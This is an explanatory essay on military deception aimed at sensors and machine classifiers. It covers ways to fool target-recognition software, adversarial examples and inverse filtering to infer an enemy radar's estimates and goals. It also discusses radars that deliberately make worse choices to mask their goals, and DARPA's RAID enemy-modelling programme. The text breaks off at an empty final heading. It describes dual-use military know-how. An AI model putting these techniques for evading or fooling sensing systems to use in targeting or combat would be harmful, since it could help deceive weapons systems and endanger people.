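# Deceiving Enemy Sensors and Classifiers with Models of Enemy Behaviour

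## Signatures, sensors and machine classifiers in military deception

Military deception means misleading an enemy so that it acts, or fails to act, to the deceiver's advantage. During the siege of Ragusa in 1171, the Venetians put up a cardboard fort where it seemed to threaten the city's defenders, as Bell and Whaley recount in *Cheating and Deception* (1982). Such a trick had to fool human observers and the commander who relied on them. Today cameras, thermal imagers, radars and radio receivers do much of the observing. They produce more data than people can go through, so armed forces increasingly use machine-learning software to sort it first. In *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a technical note from the US Army's engineering research centre, Yu and Chopra expect such software to become steadily more embedded in military decisions. Software that finds or identifies military objects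 in sensor data is called automatic target recognition (ATR).

In this kind of deception, an observer uses sensors and software to find out what is out there, while a deceiver decides what the observer gets to see. The observer receives a signature, which is the pattern by which an object or unit appears to a sensor, such as its shape, heat, radar echo or radio traffic. Whether better sensors and AI help finders or hiders is disputed. In 2019, a writer in War on the Rocks attributed the old expectation that finders would win largely to wishful thinking.

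Formal definitions of deception emphasize what the enemy does. In the U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), a field manual for planners, deception must make enemy decision-makers take specific actions, or refrain from them, in ways that help the deceiver's mission. In *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980) split this into three aims: to shape the enemy's beliefs, to influence the enemy's actions through those beliefs, and to profit from the actions. They complain that people often call a deception successful when it has achieved only the first. The complaint is fair, and it applies with some force to experiments on classifiers, where researchers usually measure only whether the classifier gives the wrong label.

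### Hiding the true and showing the false

J. Bowyer Bell, who studied insurgencies, and Barton Whaley, who studied surprise in war, wanted a general theory of deception and found that almost nobody except stage magicians had tried to write one. They define deception as "the advantageous distortion of perceived reality". They argue that every deception works by hiding the real or showing the false, and that there are three ways of doing each.

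Hiding can mean masking, where a thing blends into its background, as a grey warship does at sea. It can mean repackaging, where the thing looks like something else, as some insects look like sticks. Or it can mean dazzling, for when the pursuer already knows you are there: an octopus squirts ink and leaves. Showing can mean mimicking, as when one bird's egg copies the eggs of the nest it lands in. It can mean inventing something that does not exist; one kind of anglerfish dangles a lure that resembles a small swimming fish. And it can mean decoying, where a bird flutters off as if crippled to draw a predator away from her brood. (Soldiers use "decoy" more broadly, for any object or emission that imitates a real target. Bell and Whaley would probably file most of those under mimicking or inventing.)

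By their account, all showing also hides something, but hiding almost never involves showing. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989) gives an example from the air war over Vietnam, in which F-4 Phantom fighters used electronic disguise to imitate slower F-105s on a routine bombing mission. Observers who took the F-4s for bombers therefore did not realise that they were fighters.

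### Doubt and false certainty

Hiding and showing describe what the deceiver does. The U.S. Army also distinguishes two types of deception by their intended effect on the observer. Ambiguity-increasing deception gives the enemy several plausible explanations at once, in the hope that they will delay, become paralysed or spread their forces thinly to cover every possibility. It tends to work on commanders who dislike risk. Ambiguity-decreasing deception reinforces a belief the enemy already holds until the enemy is "especially certain and very wrong". It is suited to strong-minded opponents, but is harder to plan because it requires thorough knowledge of how the enemy collects and processes information.

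A little mathematics makes the difference exact. Treat the observer's belief as a set of probabilities, one for each thing the deceiver might be up to. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, do this for software agents that try to conceal where they are heading, and they measure the observer's doubt by Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

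Suppose there are three possible landing sites. If the observer thinks them equally likely, the entropy H is about 1.58 bits, the maximum for three sites. If the observer gives one site a 90 per cent probability and the others 5 per cent each, H drops to about 0.57 bits. Ambiguity-increasing deception raises H, while ambiguity-decreasing deception lowers it by making the observer confident in the wrong site. H is the same whether the favoured site is right or wrong, so an observer cannot tell from confidence alone whether the assessment is accurate or the result of deception.

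In practice the two types overlap. Daniel and colleagues place them at opposite ends of a scale from utter confusion to convinced misdirection. They observe that plans to mislead often end up merely confusing the enemy, because a prudent commander keeps some reserve against other possibilities. They put Germany's deception of Stalin before the 1941 invasion near the misdirection end of the scale. Stalin expected an ultimatum before any attack, but Germany invaded without issuing one.

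### From object to strike

*Like Moths to a False Flame* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Russian and Chinese doctrine uses a command post's radio signature to target it. Mobile intercept units detect the emissions and locate the post, a drone flies over to confirm it, and artillery fires, preferably before anyone there can react. Dolan is a US Army captain who trains battalion intelligence staff at the National Training Center in California, where the regiment that plays the enemy uses the same sequence against visiting American units. The regiment's drones have little time on station, so they stay over a suspected post only long enough to confirm it.

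Machine learning adds a few links to the chain. The command post (the object) gives off a signature, and a sensor turns it into data. A detector locates something of interest in the data, and a classifier labels it. Sensor fusion combines that label with evidence from other sensors or other moments. Then a person or a program decides to attack, and a weapon is launched. The deceiver can interfere at any link to cause either a false negative, in which the observer misses a real target, or a false positive, in which the observer mistakes something else for a target.

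| Link | To cause a false negative | To cause a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Make the post resemble something harmless | Set up a decoy post |
| Signature | Suppress heat, echoes or radio traffic | Imitate or amplify them elsewhere |
| Sensor | Jam it, or stay out of its view | Send it an imitation of a real signal |
| Detector or classifier | Push the real post's score below the alarm level | Push a decoy's score above it |
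| Fusion | Make one sensor contradict another | Give several sensors matching false evidence |
| Decision | Get a true report dismissed | Get a false report believed |
| Strike | Move the post before the weapon arrives | Draw the weapon onto a decoy in its last moments |

FlightGlobal reported in 2020 that the Pentagon worries an enemy could trick AI into either detecting targets that do not exist or missing ones that do. Most academic work on fooling classifiers has a narrower range of military uses. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks that hide objects, causing false negatives, and judged many of them impractical in the field because they require too much knowledge of the enemy's system.

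Roughly, hiding aims to cause false negatives and showing aims to cause false positives, but a single act can do both. For example, a tank that passes for a truck causes a false negative for tanks and a false positive for trucks.

Fusion makes deception harder, and the same RAND research recommends it as a protection. The principle is older than the software. In a 1944 report that Daniel and colleagues discuss, a planner at Allied headquarters wrote that an enemy will act on information only when a second source confirms it. How much fusion helps depends on the rule for combining the sensors. If the observer fires only when two sensors agree, a decoy has to fool both, but a real command post can escape by hiding from either one. If one sensor is enough to trigger a strike, a decoy has to fool only one of them, but the command post has to hide from both.

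Deception can also target the decisions people make from sensor data. The U.S. Army cites the escape of three German warships from Brest in February 1942. The Germans had jammed British coastal radar at the same time every day until the operators attributed the interference to the atmosphere. On the day of the escape, the operators noticed the jamming but had learned to ignore it. People who work with AI can develop the opposite habit of believing it too readily. Defense One (2025) reports that China's *PLA Daily* has warned officers about this and proposed including deception in simulations so that commanders learn when to overrule the machine.

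American doctrine normally treats the enemy's reconnaissance as only a conduit that carries the false story to the person who decides. An autonomous targeting system selects and engages targets without a further human decision once someone has activated it. Because no person decides after the system identifies a target, fooling its recognition software may be enough to fool the whole chain.

### How a classifier learns

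Engineers train a classifier on examples instead of writing down what a tank looks like. They collect a large number of images, and people label each one, for example as a tank, truck or bus. The classifier is a long calculation that turns an image into a score for each label, using many adjustable numbers called parameters. At first the scores are close to random. A training program compares them with the correct label, computes the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. Finally, the engineers test the classifier on labelled images they kept out of training.

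The resulting rule fits the examples, but it can do so for odd reasons. If most of the tanks in the training images stood on bare earth, the classifier may treat bare earth as evidence of a tank. Testing it on the images kept back will not detect this if most of the tanks in those images also stood on bare earth.

Classifiers tend to fail on inputs unlike their training examples. Many divide a total score of one among the labels they have, so a system with only "tank", "truck" and "bus" has to share that total among those three even when the camera is pointing at a combine harvester, and it may well give one of them 95 per cent. Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, two US Army officers writing for the Modern War Institute, advise commanders to confront enemy AI with unexpected data, since these tools recognise patterns well but cope badly when something from outside their training changes the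 meaning of a scene. But a deceiver who just shows the system something strange does not know which label it will produce. Adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters by optimisation so that a model misreads them, are a more targeted way to cause errors. The National Academies also warn that camouflage and deception can corrupt a system's training images and labels, as well as the data it receives in use.

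A classifier raises an alarm when a score passes a chosen threshold, and decoys can lead an observer to raise that threshold. Suppose a valley holds 10 tanks and 30 decoys, and the classifier flags 9 of the tanks and 24 of the decoys. Only 9 of its 33 alarms, about 27 per cent, are real. To waste less fire on decoys, the observer raises the threshold. The classifier now flags only 6 decoys, but it also flags only 5 tanks. The decoys were meant to cause false positives, but they also led to four more false negatives, with no change to the tanks themselves.

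### The deceiver's loop

To choose a signature by more than guesswork, the deceiver needs to predict how the enemy's system will interpret it. The deceiver observes the system, builds a model of it, uses the model to choose a signature, shows that signature, watches how the enemy reacts, and revises the model, then repeats the process.

A model of "the enemy system" can be a model of its sensor, its classifier or its decision-maker. A sensor model is mostly physics and geography, and describes what the sensor can detect, at what resolution, and where and when it points. A classifier model predicts which label the classifier will assign to given data. A decision-maker model represents the beliefs and aims of a commander or program and predicts the response to a given report. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) describes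 similar work in computer security, where defenders use machine learning to predict intruders' moves and to generate convincing fake files and machines.

A deception can fail because of an error in any of the three models. Daniel and colleagues list four ways a false signal can fail: it may never arrive, arrive garbled, arrive intact but be misinterpreted, or be interpreted as intended but disbelieved. A signal that never arrives usually suggests an error in the model of the sensor. Many American deceptions in the Pacific in the Second World War failed because Japan lacked the reconnaissance to notice them, according to *Deception In The 21st Century*. Misinterpretation suggests an error in the model of the classifier, or of the analyst who did the same job at that time, and disbelief suggests an error in the model of the decision-maker.

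Watching the reaction is the weak step, because the deceiver rarely sees the classifier's label or score. Dolan would judge success by what the enemy does, such as whether the guns fire on the false post. But the guns may stay silent either because the gunners saw through the decoy or because they were short of shells. An enemy who realises they are being watched can also stage a reaction, and Daniel and colleagues point out that the two sides have then switched roles.

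Commanders followed this loop for centuries with only their own judgement as a model of the enemy. The best-known case is Fortitude South, the Allied plan to make Germany expect the main invasion of 1944 at the Pas de Calais and treat Normandy as a diversion. The Allies had learned from reconnaissance and intercepted messages that Hitler and his advisers already thought Calais the likeliest target, so the planners reinforced that belief. They gave George Patton, the general the Germans expected to lead the main attack, command of a largely fictitious army, transmitted fake radio traffic for it, and had double agents report on it. They learned from decrypted German messages how the Germans were responding to parts of the wider deception. Strong German forces stayed around Calais for six weeks after the Normandy landings.

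It is hard to say how much of that the deception caused. Daniel and colleagues concede that when a deceiver reinforces what the enemy already believes, nobody can know whether the enemy would have gone on believing it anyway. The planners also had no way to test the deception on the German high command before using it. By contrast, a deceiver who captures an enemy classifier, or trains a passable imitation of one, can test thousands of signatures on it before showing the enemy any.

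## Estimating what an enemy radar believes and wants

A radar reveals more to its opponents than most sensors do, because it has to transmit. A drone with a suitable receiver can detect when a radar beam is on it, how long the beam stays and what sort of pulse it carries. If the radar sweeps at a fixed rate, this reveals little about what it has found. But a cognitive radar adapts its waveform, beam or schedule to what it has learned about its target, so a deceiver who can't see the radar's output can try to infer from its transmissions what it has learned.

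Vikram Krishnamurthy, an electrical engineer at Cornell University, has developed much of the mathematics for this with several co-authors, with funding from the US Air Force and later from Lockheed Martin. Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Adversarial Radar Inference*, asks how to estimate where the radar's software places its target, and how to estimate what the radar is trying to achieve when it picks one waveform or beam schedule over another. ("Belief" and "goal" are shorthand here, for a set of probabilities in the tracking software and for a quantity that the software maximises.)

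### Tracking the tracker

Suppose the deceiver flies a drone within view of the radar. At each time step k there are four quantities to keep apart:

- x, the drone's true position, which the deceiver knows and the radar does not
- y, the radar's measurement of that position, which is noisy and which the deceiver never sees
- π, the radar's belief, meaning the probabilities its software gives to each possible position once it has taken in y
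- a, the radar's action, such as where it points its beam, as the deceiver observes it through noise of its own

Ordinary tracking works from y towards x. Inverse filtering starts from x and a, and works towards π. It estimates the enemy's estimate.

The simplest case has one dimension and bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise. The radar's software assumes that the drone moves by the rule xₖ₊₁ = A xₖ + w, where w is a random push with variance Q, and that each measurement is y = C x + v, where v is measurement noise with variance R. Under those assumptions the best possible tracker is the Kalman filter, a standard method that boils the belief down to a single best estimate x̂ and a variance. At every step it predicts the next position, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and moves part of the way towards the measurement:

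x̂ₖ₊₁ = A x̂ₖ + ψ (yₖ₊₁ − C A x̂ₖ)

The fraction ψ is the gain. The gain and the variance depend on A, C, Q, R and the radar's initial variance, but not on what the radar measures. A deceiver who knows those five numbers can therefore calculate both in advance, and only x̂ remains unknown.

The deceiver cannot see yₖ₊₁ either, but knows how it came about: the radar measured the drone, and the deceiver knows where the drone was. Putting C xₖ₊₁ + vₖ₊₁ in place of yₖ₊₁ gives

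x̂ₖ₊₁ = (1 − ψC) A x̂ₖ + ψC xₖ₊₁ + ψ vₖ₊₁

The first term is the radar's old estimate, scaled down. The second is a number the deceiver knows. The third is random, with variance ψ²R. This has the same shape as the rule for the drone's own movement, since a hidden number changes in a known way, takes a random push, and shows itself only through noisy observations, which are now the radar's actions. So the deceiver can run a second Kalman filter whose target is the radar's estimate. Krishnamurthy calls it the inverse Kalman filter, and it needs no more computing than the ordinary one. (The chapter prints the variance of the random term as ψ² and leaves out R, which is right only when R equals 1.)

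For example, suppose A, C and Q are all 1, R is 2, and the radar points its beam exactly at its estimate. After a few steps, the variance of the radar's prediction settles at 2. The gain is this variance divided by the sum of the variance and R, which is 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5. Each new estimate is then halfway between the radar's prediction and its measurement.

Suppose the deceiver thinks the radar's estimate has been 0, and the drone is now at 10. The deceiver expects the new estimate to be 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. It then observes the beam pointing at 7, with observation noise of variance 0.5. The deceiver's steady-state gain is about 0.53, so it moves its own estimate a little over half of the way from 5 to 7 and concludes that the radar's estimate is about 6.1.

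The drone is at 10, so the radar is lagging by about four units. Its last measurement probably came out high, at around 12. If the drone stays where it is, the radar's next estimate should be about 8, and the deceiver knows roughly where the beam will point before it moves. (A radar with these settings would be surprised to find its target ten units from where it expected; the figures are for easy arithmetic.)

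Much of this knowledge comes from the model rather than from observing the radar. Without a receiver, the deceiver could still predict the radar's estimate with a variance of 0.67 from the drone's position and the radar's settings alone. Observing the radar's actions reduces the variance to 0.27.

The deceiver's model therefore needs the right settings. Suppose the radar's engineers had allowed for targets that manoeuvre more and set Q to 4. The radar's gain would then be 0.73 and its expected estimate 7.3. After observing an action of 7, a deceiver with the correct model would make a small correction downwards, whereas the deceiver with the wrong model made a large one upwards.

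### Learning how good the radar is

A deceiver who does not know the radar's sensitivity, C, can try to infer it by running the inverse filter with different candidate values and keeping the one that makes the observed actions most probable. Krishnamurthy simulated this with 1,000 data points and found that many values fit almost equally well.

A deceiver who sees only the radar's actions can estimate its sensitivity much less precisely than someone who has the radar's own measurements. The Cramér–Rao bound, the smallest variance any unbiased estimate can have, is 22 times larger for the deceiver when the true sensitivity is 0.5 and 73 times larger when it is 3. In terms of typical error, the deceiver can at best estimate the sensitivity to within 13 to 19 per cent, compared with 2 or 3 per cent for someone with the measurements. That may be enough to tell a poor radar from an excellent one,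 but it takes a thousand observations of a radar whose settings never change.

Krishnamurthy also warns of "slow learning" in a pair of Kalman filters estimating the same unknown constant, such as the threat posed by a hovering drone. One filter measures the constant directly. The other receives only a noisy version of the first one's estimate, and passes its own estimate back for the first to build on. With an ordinary filter, the variance falls in proportion to 1/k after k steps. Here it falls in proportion to k^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many steps instead of twice as many. Any amount of noise between the filters produces this same slower rate, and without noise the rate returns to 1/k.

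This happens because a filter whose estimate is already precise barely changes it in response to new measurements. If its precision (one divided by the variance) is p, the weight it gives to a new measurement shrinks like 1/p. The second filter has to detect this shrinking response through noise that stays the same size, so each step adds only about 1/p² of new precision. Precision that increases at this rate grows like the cube root of time.

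Slow learning is a problem for a deceiver who wants to learn something fixed, cannot measure it, and has to rely on eavesdropping alone. The chapter's introduction is too broad in presenting it as a feature of inverse filtering in general. In the drone example, the deceiver already knows x, and the radar's gain stays at 0.5 instead of fading because the drone keeps moving. The deceiver's variance therefore reaches its steady value within a few steps. In the chapter's game, where two sides take turns measuring the unknown number for themselves while eavesdropping on each other, the variance falls as 2/k, which is only twice the usual figure.

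### Does the radar have a goal?

An estimate of the radar's belief helps to predict its next few actions, but to predict what it will do in a new situation, the deceiver also needs a model of its goals. Inferring an agent's goals from its observed choices is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Most IRL methods assume that the agent has a goal and look for the one that best fits its choices. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2020) first tests whether any goal fits, using a method from economics for checking whether any goal could explain a shopper's purchases.

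The economist Sydney Afriat published the theorem behind it in 1967. Suppose someone records N shopping trips. On trip t the prices are αₜ and the shopper buys the quantities βₜ, spending the whole of a fixed budget. Is there some utility function, a score that rises with every good, which the shopper was maximising each time? Afriat proved that there is one exactly when it is possible to find numbers uₜ, and positive numbers λₜ, such that for every pair of trips s and t

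uₛ − uₜ − λₜ αₜ·(βₛ − βₜ) ≤ 0

Here uₜ is the utility of the basket the shopper bought on trip t, and λₜ is how much a little extra money would have been worth on that trip. The inequality limits how much better basket s can be than basket t to λₜ times its extra cost at trip t's prices. If basket s would have cost less on trip t and the shopper didn't buy it, its utility must be lower. Fifty trips give 2,450 such inequalities, which an ordinary linear programming solver can check.

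For a radar, the goods can be beam time on different targets. The deceiver flies several drones, each with a receiver that measures what share of the time the beam spends on it. Each drone's "price" is how precisely the radar can already predict its position. This price is high for a drone that flies steadily and low for one that swerves, so the deceiver sets the prices by manoeuvring. The radar's budget is a cap on the average precision over all the drones.

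In an example with two drones and a budget of 1, the first-round prices are 1 and 2, and the radar gives the drones 0.2 and 0.4 of its time. In the second round the prices are 2 and 1, and it gives them 0.4 and 0.2. Each split costs exactly 1 in the round it is chosen. In either round the radar could have had the other split for 0.8, so its first choice implies that it ranks the first split higher, and its second choice implies the reverse. No fixed goal explains both choices. In Afriat's terms, u₂ − u₁ must be at most −0.2λ₁, and u₁ − u₂ must be at most −0.2λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −0.2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ are positive. If the radar had instead chosen 0.4 and 0.3, and then 0.3 and 0.4, the rejected split would have been over budget in each round, at 1.1, and there would be no contradiction.

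When the inequalities do have a solution, the theorem also supplies a utility function that explains the data:

U(β) = min over t of { uₜ + λₜ αₜ·(β − βₜ) }

The reconstructed utility is one of infinitely many that fit the data. The data determine at most how the radar ranks its options, and they constrain that ranking only loosely between the observed points. In simulations with 50 rounds, Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave a radar three different utilities in turn for choosing its waveform. The radar passed the test for utility maximization each time, and they could reconstruct a utility that accounted for its choices. Radars that chose at random failed the test with high probability.

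### Manoeuvring to sharpen the test

Small receiver errors can make a consistent radar look inconsistent. To allow for this, the test in the same paper adds slack to every inequality and finds the smallest amount, Φ, that makes them all solvable. Simulations then estimate how much slack measurement noise alone would require. If Φ is larger than noise can plausibly explain, the deceiver concludes that the radar is not maximising anything. The deceiver can set the risk of wrongly dismissing a goal-driven radar at, say, 5 per cent, and the test provably stays within that limit.

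There is no such guarantee against the opposite mistake, taking an aimless radar for a goal-driven one, and its rate depends heavily on how the drones fly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated three drones over 20 rounds, with a standard error of 0.1 in the measured shares of beam time. When they chose the manoeuvres at random, the test mistook every aimless radar for a goal-driven one. They then used an algorithm to improve the manoeuvres. At each step, it nudged all of them up or down at random, compared the error rate with that of the opposite nudge, and shifted the manoeuvres in the better direction. After 200 steps, the error rate had fallen from 1 to about 0.2.

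That is a large improvement, but the search needed at least 40,000 simulated runs of 20 rounds each, so a deceiver would have to do it on a computer model of the radar and hope that the manoeuvres still worked on the real one. The aimless radars in the simulation also allocated their beams at random, and no engineer would build a radar that did so. The realistic alternative to a cognitive radar is one with a fixed schedule, which satisfies Afriat's inequalities trivially because βₛ − βₜ is always zero. An analyst would notice that such a radar never reacts, but the test itself separates consistent from erratic behaviour, and a radar following a simple set of rules can be perfectly consistent.

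### Designing interference around the radar's response

A jammer that considers only what the radar is doing now will always lag behind a radar that can adapt. With a model of the radar's goal, the jammer can calculate how the radar would respond to each kind of interference and pick the kind that leaves the radar worst off after it has responded.

Suppose a radar always picks whichever of two frequency bands has the better ratio of signal to interference and noise. Its signal strength is 10 in band A and 6 in band B, and the background noise is 1 in each. The deceiver has 4 units of jamming power. Putting all of it into band A cuts the ratio there from 10 to 2, but the radar then moves to band B, where the ratio is 6. If the deceiver moves all the jamming to B, the radar returns to A, where the ratio is 10 again. A deceiver who knows how the radar chooses would put 2.75 units into A and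 1.25 into B. The ratio is then about 2.7 in both bands, and the radar gains nothing by moving.

*Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) uses a more general version of this set-up. The deceiver sends interference, and the radar responds with the waveform that gives the best ratio within its power budget. The deceiver already knows that the radar maximises this ratio, and uses a variant of Afriat's test to recover the budget instead. This assumption is plausible, since an opponent may well guess a radar's purpose without knowing its power budget.

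The weak point is that Afriat's theorem returns a family of utilities rather than a single one. They all fit the choices already observed, but they can imply different responses to interference the radar has never met, and the jammer's plan depends on that response. The deceiver could narrow the family with more probing, but this would show the radar's operators more of what the jammer can do.

### A radar that hides its goal

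The discussion of Afriat's test in Krishnamurthy's chapter ended with the question of how to build a smart sensor that looks dumb. *How Can a Cognitive Radar Mask Its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2021) gave a first answer, which is for the radar to deliberately make slightly worse choices so that an opponent misreads its goal. The paper calls this inverse-inverse reinforcement learning because it is designed to defeat IRL. Other researchers have applied related ideas to vehicles that conceal where they are heading.

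The utilities that fit a radar's observed choices form a region in the space of possible utilities. If the radar always maximizes its true utility, that utility tends to lie well inside the region. It then satisfies Afriat's inequalities by a wide margin, so a sensible opponent would consider it a good guess. By altering its choices slightly, the radar can shift the region so that its true utility lies near the edge and looks like a poor explanation of the data. The radar's designers choose how near the edge it lies, and in the extreme case it no longer fits the data.

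How far a radar must depart from its best choice to mask its utility depends on which utility it is maximising. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, compared two utilities in simulation and found that one required departures about ten times smaller than the other for the same degree of masking.

*Meta-Cognition* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) simulated 20 rounds in which the radar balanced its own performance against confusing an opponent whose observations were noisy. The opponent used the noisy version of Afriat's test, set to a 5 per cent risk of wrongly dismissing a goal-driven radar.

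| Weight the radar gives to masking | Radar's loss of utility | Chance that its true utility fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 0.077 | 0.74 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

So for a loss of 0.05, the radar's true goal would fail the test 93 per cent of the time. The paper gives no units for the loss. The simulation's settings imply a best available utility of about 1.2 per round, so 0.05 would be around 4 per cent of one round's utility, or a far smaller share if it is the total over all 20 rounds. The paper describes the loss as increasing with the weight, but it does not rise steadily, probably because the search algorithm finds good choices for the radar but not always the best ones. When the opponent accepted a 10 per cent risk, raising the last column to 1 lost the radar 0.3, six times the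 0.05 above.

The last column also overstates how badly the opponent would do. It gives the chance that the radar's true utility fails the test, but the opponent's test accepts any utility that fits. The chance that the opponent concludes the radar has no goal is therefore no higher than the column's figure, and may be much lower. Otherwise, the opponent would still infer a goal, possibly the wrong one, which may be just as useful to a radar trying to avoid tailor-made jamming.

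A more serious limitation is that the method assumes an unsuspecting opponent. An opponent who knew that radars of this type mask their goals would stop favouring utilities in the middle of the region and start looking near its edge. Pattanayak and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest treating the contest as a game in which the opponent moves first. They do not develop the idea, partly because such a game is not guaranteed to have a single stable solution.

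### Unknown models and radars with several jobs

The inverse Kalman filter needs straight-line relationships and Gaussian noise, and real tracking often has neither. For example, a sensor that measures only a target's bearing gives readings that are not proportional to its position. *Inverse Particle Filter* (Singh, Chattopadhyay and Mishra, 2024) replaces the single estimate with many particles, each a guess at what the radar measured and the estimate it produced. The deceiver knows where the drone is, so the filter can draw a plausible measurement for each particle and run it through a copy of the radar's tracking software. It then gives more weight to the particles whose estimates best match the action the radar took. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the result approaches the best possible inverse filter as the number of particles grows.

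They also address how the deceiver could manage without a copy of the radar's tracking software. In their simulations, the filter gave reasonably accurate estimates even when it assumed a simple tracker and the radar was using a different one. For cases where the deceiver does not know the model at all, they propose a version that learns it with neural networks. This is probably the most important extension because, as Singh and colleagues point out, the earlier inverse filters apply only where the deceiver has perfect information about the system. Learning the model requires data, though, and the deceiver may not get much from an enemy radar before having to act.

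Afriat's test assumes that a radar's goal stays constant, but a multi-function radar's priorities may change as it switches between searching for new targets, tracking known ones and guiding missiles. In the two-drone example, a radar set to favour the second drone in the first round and the first drone in the next would appear irrational even if it followed both settings perfectly. Krishnamurthy proposes statistical tests for sudden changes of utility, which would let an analyst split the record into stretches with a constant goal, although each stretch would contain less evidence than the full record.

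### What the method takes for granted

The inverse filter works even if the drone doesn't move at random in the way the radar's software assumes, because the deceiver puts the drone's actual position into the equation. But the deceiver still has to know what the software assumes about the drone. If the radar learns the drone's habits as it goes, the deceiver must also estimate the radar's estimate of those habits, which Krishnamurthy says makes the task substantially more complex.

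The deceiver also has to see the radar's actions and know how they depend on its belief. This is easiest when the radar points its beam at the target's estimated position, because the beam's direction then reveals the estimate. An infrared camera transmits nothing, so the deceiver may see no sign of its estimates until a weapon arrives. Even with a radar, an operator or a higher command post may change the software's decision, in which case the deceiver is modelling two decision-makers as if they were one.

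Afriat's test depends most on its assumption about the budget. Economists can observe prices directly, but here the researchers have to argue that a radar behaves as though manoeuvres set prices and its precision has an upper limit. It is at least as natural to suppose that the radar is limited only by time, so that the shares of beam time add up to one whatever the drones do. The prices would then be the same in every round, and any behaviour would pass the test. The test can reject behaviour only to the extent that manoeuvring changes the options available to the radar.

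A radar might also respond badly on purpose if its operators know that someone is probing it, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues noted a year before the first paper on masking.

The results in these papers are proofs and computer simulations, and none of the papers uses recordings from a working radar. The simulated radar usually obeys the same equations the deceiver uses to analyse it. According to Krishnamurthy's 2020 chapter, a collaborator at the Air Force Research Laboratory would provide a test bed for emulating radar waveforms in realistic conditions. This would be a harder test than simulation, although the test bed's users would still know which radar they were emulating.

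## Predicting enemy decisions and disguising one's own

The commander who reads a radar's reports is much harder to model than the radar, which has a limited choice of beams and waveforms. The commander can hide, bluff, wait or attack from an unexpected direction. In *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, Kott and Ownby (2015) write that to reason about such an enemy, software would need to recognise the enemy's plan, detect any deception in the evidence for it, and choose a plan that allows for the enemy's countermoves. Kott worked at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which funded a serious attempt to automate these tasks in the 2000s.

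### Reading plans and looking ahead

By American military convention, one's own side is Blue and the enemy is Red. Suppose Red can attack along a northern or a southern road. In plan recognition, Blue lists the plans Red might be following and judges how well each explains what Red has done so far. If Blue sees trucks carrying bridging equipment, and only the northern road crosses a river, the northern plan becomes more probable. Blue needs to know how Red usually carries out each plan, which it learns from doctrine, earlier battles and exercises.

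Game search predicts the enemy's decision by working out which move would benefit him most. Suppose the northern attack is worth 8 to Red if Blue's reserve stays where it is, but only 2 if the reserve moves to meet it, while the southern attack is worth 5 either way. A program that evaluates only Red's move predicts an attack in the north, but one that also evaluates Blue's reply predicts an attack in the south, because Blue would move the reserve to meet a northern attack.

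Both predictions assume that Red sees the situation as Blue does. If Red believes that Blue's drones are grounded and the reserve won't move in time, Red expects 8 from the northern road and takes it. Blue therefore has to model Red's beliefs about Blue, and can try to change them through deception.

A program can seem to anticipate an enemy's decisions without doing so. Kott and Ownby describe CADET, a rule-based planning tool for US Army brigades. If a plan had one unit passing through another's lines, for example, a rule added artillery fire from any enemy guns in range, and further rules added the friendly response. In a blind test, officers gave CADET's plans an average of 4.2 out of 10 and plans by human staffs 4.4, which is no real difference. The judges never felt that CADET paid too little attention to the enemy. Yet it did not look ahead at all and could not reason about deception,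 and Kott and Ownby call its apparent foresight "largely an illusion".

### The RAID programme

DARPA's next attempt, Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID), ran from 2004 to 2008 and dealt with infantry fighting irregular forces in a city. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes its design and first results.

RAID had two main modules. The adversarial reasoning module estimated the mood and goals of each enemy team from its movements, then searched through moves and countermoves to predict where the team would go over the next 30 minutes. Ownby and Kott estimated the problem's complexity at about 10 to the power of 10,700, so the software followed only a few promising branches. The deception reasoning module looked for feints, decoys and hidden forces. It weighed what Blue had observed against what Red would have to give up to attempt a deception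 and what Red would gain if it worked.

In the 2005 experiments, five experienced wargamers commanded 20 simulated Red teams. A Blue commander fought each scenario twice, several days apart, once with RAID's advice and once with a staff of four. Nobody told the Red players whether RAID or the staff was helping Blue, and they couldn't tell.

The Red players attempted nine feints. RAID identified four and the human staff three, a difference that was not statistically significant. These counts leave out false alarms, which matter just as much, since software that labelled every movement a feint would have identified all nine.

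RAID predicted movement much better than the staff, whose average error was about twice as large. Its effect on the battles is less clear. Commanders scored higher with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs of games, but if RAID made no difference, they would still do so at least that often about one time in four. The conditions also suited software because both sides could see every unit on the map, as in chess, so the deception module had nothing hidden to find.

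Later experiments removed that advantage. Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, report games in which each side began with information on only 20 to 25 per cent of the other's forces. They measured an estimate's error by drawing a circle around each estimated position of an enemy team and widening the circles until they contained half of the teams' real positions. Sixty per cent of RAID's estimates had an error of 76 metres or less, compared with 115 metres or less for the same share of the staff's estimates.

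This is better evidence than the first phase produced, because finding concealed forces was now part of the task. But the measure doesn't penalise wrong guesses, so marking more positions on the map tends to raise the score. Kott and Milks also give no new count of feints, so the nine from 2005 remain the programme's clearest figure on recognising a deliberate trick. The Army later tested RAID in exercises with real soldiers and vehicles, and by 2008 it was reportedly adopting RAID for its intelligence and command systems.

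### Hiding a destination

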